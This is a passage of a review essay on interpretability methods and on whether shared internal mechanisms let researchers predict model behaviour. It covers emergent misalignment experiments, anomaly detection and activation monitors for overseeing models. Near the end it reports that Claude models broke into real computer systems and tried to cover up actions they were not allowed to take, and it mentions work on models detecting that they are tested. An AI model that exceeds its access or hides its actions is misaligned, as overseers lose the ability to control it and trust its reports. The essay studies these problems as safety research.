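In an earlier study, *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined whether the alignment map itself carries over. They told Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, to say yes only if an amount lay between two limits, and it was right 85% of the time. They used a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how large each subspace should be.

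Two of the four proposed algorithms fit well. One has a variable for whether the amount is above the lower limit, and its highest IIA was 90%. The other adds a variable for the upper limit, and its highest IIA was 86%. An algorithm that measures the distance from the midpoint reached only 70%, and one that stores the limits as a pair reached 72%.

Wu and colleagues tested the one-variable algorithm on new limits by fitting a map using only the limits $5.49 and $8.49, then freezing it and switching to $2.51 and $5.51. The IIA was 94% before the switch and 95% after. For the two-variable algorithm, putting unrelated text before the instruction reduced the IIA from 86% to 83%, as did asking for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". Each figure is for the best location in that setting, and the best location may differ between settings, but the pattern of scores across locations also stayed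 similar.

They ran the same search on a network with random weights. Its IIA was as high as 69% at some locations, about the same as always giving the most common answer would score, but it fell to 0% on all of these checks. This supports the earlier advice to freeze a map and test it on different inputs.

The changes were mild, since Alpaca's accuracy was never below 84%. So the study mainly shows that the map still works when the model still does the task well. However, on 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong, the IIA for the two-variable algorithm was still 71%, well above the roughly 50% that a random map gives. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model uses the same mechanism on these inputs and narrowly misses the right answer. If so, two models could share the mechanism and still give different answers on borderline inputs.

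### Training a network to follow an algorithm

Researchers can also choose an algorithm in advance and train a network to follow it, a method called interchange intervention training. Geiger and colleagues used it in the experiment with grids of handwritten digits. If the training error on all swaps reaches zero, the algorithm is guaranteed to be an abstraction of the network on the training inputs.

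Another network in that experiment was trained without swaps to make each digit readable from its assigned part of the layer. It got none of the new combinations of digits right, so having the information in the right place was not enough. Combining this training with swaps gave the best result, 96%, slightly more than swaps alone.

The benefits varied more in a navigation task, where a network reads a command and a map and produces a series of moves. The high-level model has variables for the target's size, color and shape, and its horizontal and vertical distance. Geiger and colleagues tested new combinations of colors and sizes in the commands, and new directions and lengths in the moves. The table gives the share of answers in which every move was correct.

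| Training method | New colors | New sizes | New directions | New lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.0% | 41.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Making the variables readable | 76.9% | 39.5% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| Swaps | 74.1% | 65.7% | 0.3% | 10.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 74.8% | 14.7% | 25.8% |

Training on swaps helped a lot with sizes, but for colors it did no better than making the variables readable. Even the best network failed on most new directions and lengths. The algorithm also described the network poorly there, with an IIA of 11.8% for directions and 8.5% for lengths, compared with more than 70% for colors and sizes.

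It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the imposed structure, since ordinary training on images with swapped digits did nearly as well in the digit experiment. But the cause may matter less than the result to someone who controls the training of both networks. Training both on swaps that cover the expected changes should make the networks more likely to agree, though that person would still need to check whether they do.

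### Working out where an abstraction holds

A researcher can try to find the inputs on which an abstraction holds in a network that someone else has trained. Li, Tan and colleagues did this for the formula "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$". They studied a feature that seemed to encode the final answer and had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 78%. The feature worked among inputs where "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was false.

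A short calculation shows why the score was so high. Suppose the feature really holds only $o_3$. After a swap, the network combines the source's $o_3$ with the base's own "$o_1$ and $o_2$", but the hypothesis predicts the source's final answer. The two results differ only when the source's $o_3$ is false and "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is true for exactly one of the inputs. If each $o$ is independently true half the time, the probability of this is

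$$0.5 \times 2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875.$$

The IIA would therefore be 81.25%, close to what Li, Tan and colleagues measured.

All of these failures are swaps between an input where "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is true and one where it is false. Every swap works when both inputs give it the same value. Li, Tan and colleagues also found this pattern and used it to identify the variable missing from their high-level model. They added "$o_1$ and $o_2$" and found a nearly perfect match for it elsewhere in the network. They then repeated the procedure on a weaker match in an earlier layer, which separated $o_1$ from $o_2$. This recovered the whole formula and let them reject "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)", which always gives the same answers by different steps.

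The classifier that assigns unseen inputs to a group is the part useful for prediction. In the ten-clause task, the position-only explanation worked only near the ends of the list. A classifier that used just the clause's number picked out unseen inputs on which the explanation had an IIA of 90%, and one that used features of the activations reached 98%. A forecaster can then rely on the explanation for some inputs and ignore it for others, rather than use a middling average for all of them. With two networks, this would mean finding the inputs on which the explanation holds for both.

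But the classifier also has to generalize, and Li, Tan and colleagues tested it only on inputs from the same source. Clause 10 belongs to the good group because it comes last in a list of ten. In a list of twelve it would be third from last, but a rule based on clause number would still put it in the good group.

Pîslar and colleagues use different algorithms for different groups of inputs. Their combined model might start by adding the first two numbers when $x$ is small and the last two when $x$ is larger. They assign inputs that no algorithm fits to a one-step model that returns the right answer, which is always accurate but explains nothing. They define the hypothesis's strength as the share of inputs not assigned to this one-step model.

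They tried this on a version of GPT-2 small that evaluates 64 expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". When they required an IIA of 100%, no single algorithm covered more than about half of the inputs. One combination of algorithms covered 75% and another covered 88%.

Combining algorithms explains the tested inputs better but doesn't, by itself, provide a rule for which algorithm applies to a new input. Pîslar and colleagues formed the groups by testing swaps among all 64 expressions, so they had no new inputs on which to test predictions. They also chose the groups after seeing which swaps worked, which makes a perfect score within a group less impressive. On a larger task, they would need something like Li, Tan and colleagues' classifier to make that choice for new inputs. Two networks with the same list of algorithms could still use different ones on the same new input.

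### Proofs about inputs nobody has run

A proof can cover untested inputs without assuming that they resemble the tested ones. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. Each network takes a list of four numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest. The 151 networks they trained were right on an average of 99.92% of the roughly 17 million possible lists.

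The networks all work in much the same way. A single attention head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. The largest number gets only about 53% of the attention on the list 40, 40, 40, 41, but about 93% on 38, 38, 38, 41, so the hardest lists are those where the other numbers are close to the largest.

Running the model on every list proves its exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. A shorter proof uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It checks only lists with at most three different numbers and covers the rest by making a worst-case allowance for order. This takes about $2^{25}$ operations and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.31%. An even shorter proof, which relies more heavily on the explanation, takes $2^{21}$ operations but guarantees only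 70.2%.

The guarantee gets weaker because the proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Small errors in different parts of a network may mostly cancel in practice, but unless someone can show that they do, the proof has to allow for all of them adding up. Gross and colleagues see this as a major obstacle to using the method on larger networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses the same trade-off to grade explanations, since a better one should give a tighter limit with a shorter proof.

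Of all the methods, these proofs come closest to supporting the inference from a shared mechanism to shared behavior. Gross and colleagues worked out the explanation on one network, then applied the same proof strategies to all 151. If two of the networks each have a proven accuracy of 95.31%, they can disagree on at most 9.4% of all lists, including untested ones. With the 70.2% proof, the limit is 59.6%, too high to be much use.

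The shared explanation is not enough to do this on its own, because the proof calculates a separate limit from each network's weights. If a network used a different mechanism, its limit would be low but still valid. The proof also accounts for any silent part of a network that some list could activate. But the guarantee covers only lists of four numbers from 0 to 63.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

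Gross and colleagues state exactly which inputs their result covers, which is less common in interpretability research than it should be. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers should match each claim to one of three levels of causal evidence, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They illustrate the levels with a model that refuses harmful requests:

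| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Some activations predict refusal | Someone can read refusal from this layer | The layer produces the refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | It will work on new attempts to get around the refusal |
| On one particular prompt, a change would have caused refusal | The change would have worked on that prompt | It would work on other prompts |

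Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could interpret about half of the claims as stronger than the evidence supports. They blame unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable findings. A verb like "encodes" can mean anything from a correlation to a causal role.

Their view that the third level is very hard to reach seems too pessimistic for a deterministic network, where a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the change and look at the result. Generalizing from tested prompts to others is harder, and none of the three kinds of evidence is enough to justify it without further assumptions.

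Joshi and colleagues also point out that evidence usually narrows the possible explanations to a group rather than to one. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetized. Looking at or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, the tests so far can't distinguish two networks that pass the same swaps, but a new input might.

They recommend using the theory of transportability to decide when a finding should carry over. The theory gives conditions under which a causal effect measured in one population also holds in another. To apply it, researchers have to specify which mechanisms differ between the two settings and which stay the same. They leave open, among other research questions, whether the theory can predict which prompts an edit will affect before anyone edits the model.

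## Arguments in AI alignment that rest on shared internal structure

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, including in situations nobody has tested. Researchers often have some evidence about a system's internal structure and want to predict its behavior. Four common arguments for predicting behavior from structure each need a premise that people tend to leave unstated.

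### From one model to another with the same mechanism

Interpreting a large model takes a lot of work, so researchers would like to study a smaller or earlier one and apply the findings to the large one. Sun and Toneva argue for this. They judged two Pythia models equivalent on indirect object identification, although one is about 17 times the size of the other, and concluded that it is enough to interpret the smaller one. Researchers who study misbehavior hope for something similar from model organisms, which are models that someone has deliberately trained to misbehave. The argument goes:

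1. In model A, a particular mechanism produces a particular behavior.
2. Tests on some set of inputs show that model B has the same mechanism.
3. Therefore, what researchers learn about this behavior in A, including how to stop it, is also true of B.

Sun and Toneva's evidence for the second premise comes from a single task. Emergent misalignment is a better test case. It occurs when developers train a model further on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, and the model starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) write in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* that Soligo and colleagues (2025) found similar directions in the activations of separately trained models with emergent misalignment. Intervening along these directions suppressed misaligned behavior across models.

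Haseeb and Tahir asked whether the same components are responsible. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each copy, they computed a misalignment direction by subtracting the average activations on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. They moved attention heads one at a time from the copy into the original model and measured how far each head shifted the original's activations in that direction.

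Three of the top five heads were the same in all three copies. If each list had been drawn at random from the 368 candidates, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be less than one in a thousand. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model's heads while the copy wrote answers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
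|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

They also moved the three shared heads between copies and measured how strongly a model preferred a fixed misaligned answer to a fixed aligned one. Replacing the heads with the original model's versions weakened this preference, and using heads from another copy restored between 59% and 119% of the lost preference on average.

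This is good evidence for the second premise, although each condition in the table covers only nine prompts. But the conclusion still goes too far. Someone who had studied only the finance model might expect replacing the top heads in the medical model to remove about three quarters of its misaligned answers, but it removed about two fifths. The rest must come from other parts of the model, and finding a shared mechanism is not evidence about those parts. The argument also needs the premise that B has no other pathway to the same behavior.

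Components in the same location in two models also don't necessarily have the same function. When Haseeb and Tahir took a copy trained on good medical advice and replaced the heads in the same positions as the medical model's top five, the copy's preference between aligned and misaligned answers hardly changed.

The three copies' common origin probably explains part of their similarity. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment is broad but affects some questions much more than others. They could predict this pattern from the model's activations on the questions before the harmful training. This is a reason to expect copies of one model to misbehave on similar questions, but also to be careful about assuming the same of a copy of a different model.

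The best reply is that researchers can test the conclusion instead of trusting it. They can use a finding from one model to decide where to look in another, and replacing five heads is much easier than starting from nothing. This is a sensible use of model organisms, but it doesn't justify declaring a model safe just because the heads that caused problems in another model are inactive.

### From shared concepts to shared judgments

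According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, very different minds that learn about the same world will tend to form the same concepts, because the world's structure favors some concepts over others. This would be good news for alignment. If an AI system had our concept of injury, for example, people could tell it not to injure anyone and expect it to recognize unfamiliar kinds of injury:

1. People and the AI system make the same predictions about some part of the world.
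2. People describe that part with a concept that anyone who explains it fully must also have.
3. Therefore, the AI system has the concept.
4. Therefore, it will apply the concept to new cases as people do.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of the third step. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each model also contains a latent, a variable that the agent doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. The theorem has three conditions:

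- **Agreement:** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations.
- **Mediation:** in each model, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once the latent's value is known.
- **Redundancy:** Alice's latent can be worked out from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two separate portions of a gas in equilibrium. A thermometer in either portion gives the same reading (redundancy), and once we know the temperature, we learn nothing more about the molecules in one portion from those in the other (mediation).

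If Alice's latent is natural, then Bob's latent determines it. Alice's latent can be recovered from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ alone, so it is information they share. Bob's latent mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so it must contain everything they share, including Alice's latent. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent is guaranteed to be determined by Bob's, whatever latent he uses. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, so Alice's must be recoverable from each of them alone.

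The theorem allows for small errors in its conditions. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually match, and knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first result, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

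Natural latents don't always exist, however. An exact one requires a quantity that can be computed from either of two observations alone and accounts for all the statistical dependence between them. Temperature comes close, but it's much less clear that harm or consent does.

The theorem's sense of having the concept can also be very weak. If Bob's latent is a complete record of $X_1$, it determines Alice's concept, but only as a photograph of a bike determines the bike's color. The theorem does not limit how complicated the translation can be, and unrestricted alignment maps were uninformative for the same reason. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

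The fourth step can fail even when the translation is trivial. Suppose the two small networks that copy different inputs only ever receive (0, 0) and (1, 1). The inputs' shared value is then an exact natural latent, because either input determines it and the inputs are independent given it. But the networks get this value from different inputs, so their hidden units would differ on (0, 1) and (1, 0).

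The argument also needs the translation between the human concept and the system's concept to stay correct in new situations. Redundancy doesn't ensure this, because if a concept can be read from two places, two agents can read it from different ones, and nobody will notice until the two readings differ.

Wentworth and Lorell have a partial answer. They expect a system with limited capacity to keep only the information that connects different parts of the world. They also expect a system that can't depend on any single input to track what many inputs have in common. If a network inferred a concept from a hundred inputs and went with the majority, one odd input would not mislead it, and two such networks would agree unless many inputs changed at once. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless they already tended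 to group things as adults do. This is weaker evidence about AI systems, though, because babies and adults have similar brains.

### From a shared world model to predictable actions

Two agents could also share a model of how the world works, including what their own actions would cause. Some results suggest that any sufficiently capable agent must have such a model, which invites this argument:

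1. An agent that does well under many changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure.
2. Highly capable AI systems do well under many changes.
3. Therefore, they all have roughly the same causal model.
4. Therefore, people can predict what these systems will do in new situations, and the systems will act alike.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove the first premise under certain assumptions. Their proof recovers the causal model by watching when the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent has to say whether a patient has a disease, and scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The disease has an unknown probability $p$ of less than one half, so the agent answers "no". We then tell the agent that someone will infect the patient with probability $q$ and otherwise do nothing. The best answer switches to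 "yes" when

$$q + (1-q)\,p = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} - q}{1 - q}.$$

If the agent switches at $q = 0.375$, then $p$ is 0.2. Repeating this while fixing a possible cause of the disease, such as smoking, shows how $p$ depends on that cause.

In almost all environments, an agent that always chooses optimally reveals the whole causal structure behind its score in this way. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model has errors roughly proportional to the shortfall and may miss weak causal links. The result requires the agent to do well under every change of a certain kind to any relevant variable, which Richens and Everitt list as a limitation. They also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables its score depends on, though they expect to be able to drop this assumption.

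The theorem is less useful for forecasting than it looks. Someone who already knows that an agent does well under every such change, and what counts as doing well, can work out its choices from the environment itself. The causal model follows from this knowledge, so it gives the forecaster no further information.

The fourth step also requires matching goals. An agent that scored 1 for every wrong diagnosis would need the same causal model and would give the opposite answer every time. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any goal that depends on its variables, so we can't tell from the model which of these goals the agent has.

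Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make the role of goals explicit. Planning combines a world model with a goal to choose actions, while their method combines the agent's actions with its goals to recover its world model. Both need the goal. They study agents that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to $n$ steps, and that succeed at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. If an action leads to some outcome with probability $P$, the agent's choices determine an estimate of $P$ that is off by at most

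$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $n = 50$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error limit for an outcome with a probability of 1% is about 2.1 percentage points, so the estimate could be zero or about three times the true probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent may not have to learn about some unlikely outcomes, so two capable agents could differ on the rare events that matter most for safety. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random.

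Even known and matching goals are not enough if the observations cover too little. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments and tries to maximize recoveries. It has learned exactly how each treatment affects recovery and blood pressure in ordinary patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a good level. Two world models fit everything that anyone has observed but disagree about these patients:

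| Patients | World model | Recovery with treatment 0 | Recovery with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Either | 40% | 60% |
| Taking the second drug | First | 20% | 80% |
| Taking the second drug | Second | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first world model would choose treatment 1 for patients on the drug, and a system with the second would choose treatment 0. The conflict comes from the 60% of ordinary patients whose blood pressure is poor. Nobody has seen how these patients would respond to either treatment if their blood pressure were good, so the two world models can differ on this.

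Bellot and colleagues work out how much can be inferred from the observations. Let $g$ be the share of ordinary patients who have good blood pressure, and let $r$ be the share who have good blood pressure and also recover with a given treatment. If everyone had good blood pressure, the recovery rate would be at least $r$ and at most $r + (1 - g)$. In this example, the range is 20% to 80% for treatment 0 and 40% to 100% for treatment 1. The ranges overlap, so either choice is possible.

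Suppose instead that 90% of ordinary patients had good blood pressure, and that these patients recovered 20% of the time with treatment 0 and 80% of the time with treatment 1. The ranges would then be 18% to 28% for treatment 0 and 72% to 82% for treatment 1, and an observer could be sure that the system would not choose treatment 0. This prediction is possible because the observations cover more of the new situation.

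The most promising reply is that a safety case often needs only a guarantee that a system won't take certain actions, rather than a full prediction of its behavior. Bellot and colleagues show when observers can get such a guarantee. The limits they describe also apply only to people who watch the system from outside. Someone who could read the world model from the system's activations might learn which of the two world models it has, if the reading were reliable.

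### From a verified mechanism to safety on rare inputs

Some failures may be so rare that no ordinary test would find them, and researchers hope that understanding a model's mechanism will rule them out:

1. Tests show that a certain mechanism produces the model's outputs on the tested inputs.
2. This mechanism never produces a catastrophic output.
3. Therefore, the model will not produce one on any input, however rare.

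The hope behind this argument is reasonable because behavioral tests alone can easily miss rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests will miss the failure 99% of the time, but a billion uses will produce about a thousand failures. Someone could also have trained the model to fail only on a particular rare input.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the probability of such failures from a model's weights, without having to observe one. Under the plan described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026), researchers would detect structure as the model acquires it during training, use this structure to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to lower the estimate.

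Winer would not accept the argument above. ARC counts a method as mechanistic only if it never assumes that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior, and this rule also applies to the parts of a model. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a researcher may not assume that they are correlated in general. By this standard, successful interchange interventions on sampled inputs are just more behavioral evidence, about components rather than the whole network.

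This argument also lacks the premise that there is no other pathway, and here the premise has to hold for every possible input. To rule out a silent part, like the extra unit in the altered XNOR network, researchers have to account for everything in the network that could affect the output. Checking the parts one by one isn't enough. Winer points out that no single neuron can be deceptive, because deception would depend on interactions among many neurons. He therefore wants to break a model into simple pieces that cannot combine to produce a bad result.

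The best reply is to replace the first premise with a proof. Proofs like those by Gross and colleagues have to allow for the worst case, but an estimate does not. If a hundred unexplained errors each have size 1, their sum could be as large as 100, but it is typically around 10 if they are uncorrelated. Many of ARC's methods build an estimate from terms that ARC has no reason to think are correlated. This is risky because models whose parts do act together are the kind that people worry about.

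ARC has made progress on simple cases with an algorithm that estimates the average output of a type of basic neural network more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs. But this efficiency gain is averaged over networks with random weights, and the inputs are random noise. ARC still needs methods for trained models and for the inputs that real users send.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

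Researchers could rely less on any of these arguments by checking the mechanism again on each new input, an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. Winer lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan and describes it as finding out whether outputs look good "for the right reasons". Researchers first explain why a model gives its usual outputs on trusted inputs, then test whether the same explanation accounts for its output on each new input. If it doesn't, they flag the input, and the system can withhold its answer or send it to a person to check.

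In the altered XNOR network, for example, the output on (2, 0, 0, 0) depends only on $p$ and $q$, the gaps between the paired inputs, under the usual explanation. A detector can test this by setting the extra unit to 0, its value on every trusted input. The output changes from 0 to 0.02, so the translated answer changes from 1 to 0. Something outside the usual explanation must have produced the original answer, so the detector flags the input.

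In this case, anyone could also have compared the network's answer with the circuit's. For most of what language models do, nobody has a short algorithm that gives the right answer, but researchers may still have a partial explanation to check. Counterfactual simulation, which Huang and colleagues used to predict a model's mistakes, already works somewhat like this, because a low score means that the usual variable can't reproduce the model's answer.

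For a detector to work, any important change in the mechanism must show up in the test. This is a weaker assumption than that the mechanism stays the same on new inputs, but it isn't trivial. A detector will also miss cases where the usual mechanism gives a bad answer, which may have been true of Alpaca's mistakes about price limits. It will also raise false alarms if a model often handles harmless but unusual inputs in a new way.

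The same method could help with two networks that share an abstraction. A forecaster could predict agreement on inputs that neither network's detector flags and make no prediction on the rest. Unlike the four arguments, the method requires running both networks on each input, so it is most useful when their answers are hard to compare directly, as with long pieces of text.

### What laboratories now expect from complete accounts

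A complete account of a model's mechanisms would supply many of the missing premises, especially the one about other pathways. The largest interpretability teams no longer make such an account their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that over the past year it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to whether advanced AI goes well. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, said he had been influenced by studies including Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

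Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on December 3, 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Part of the reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what a model writes. Claude models have also broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models when they did.

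Researchers outside these teams are similarly cautious. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the serious failures that behavioral tests handle badly. They also list false confidence from a partial or mistaken explanation among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

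The tools that Anthropic now emphasizes don't need a complete account of a model. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own activations into ordinary text, and according to Lindsey, the company already uses monitors based on such tools. A monitor reads a model's activations on the current input, so it doesn't have to predict behavior on inputs that nobody has run. But a translation into text is also a kind of alignment map, and it has to stay accurate on unusual inputs, where a monitor matters most. Lindsey does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defense.
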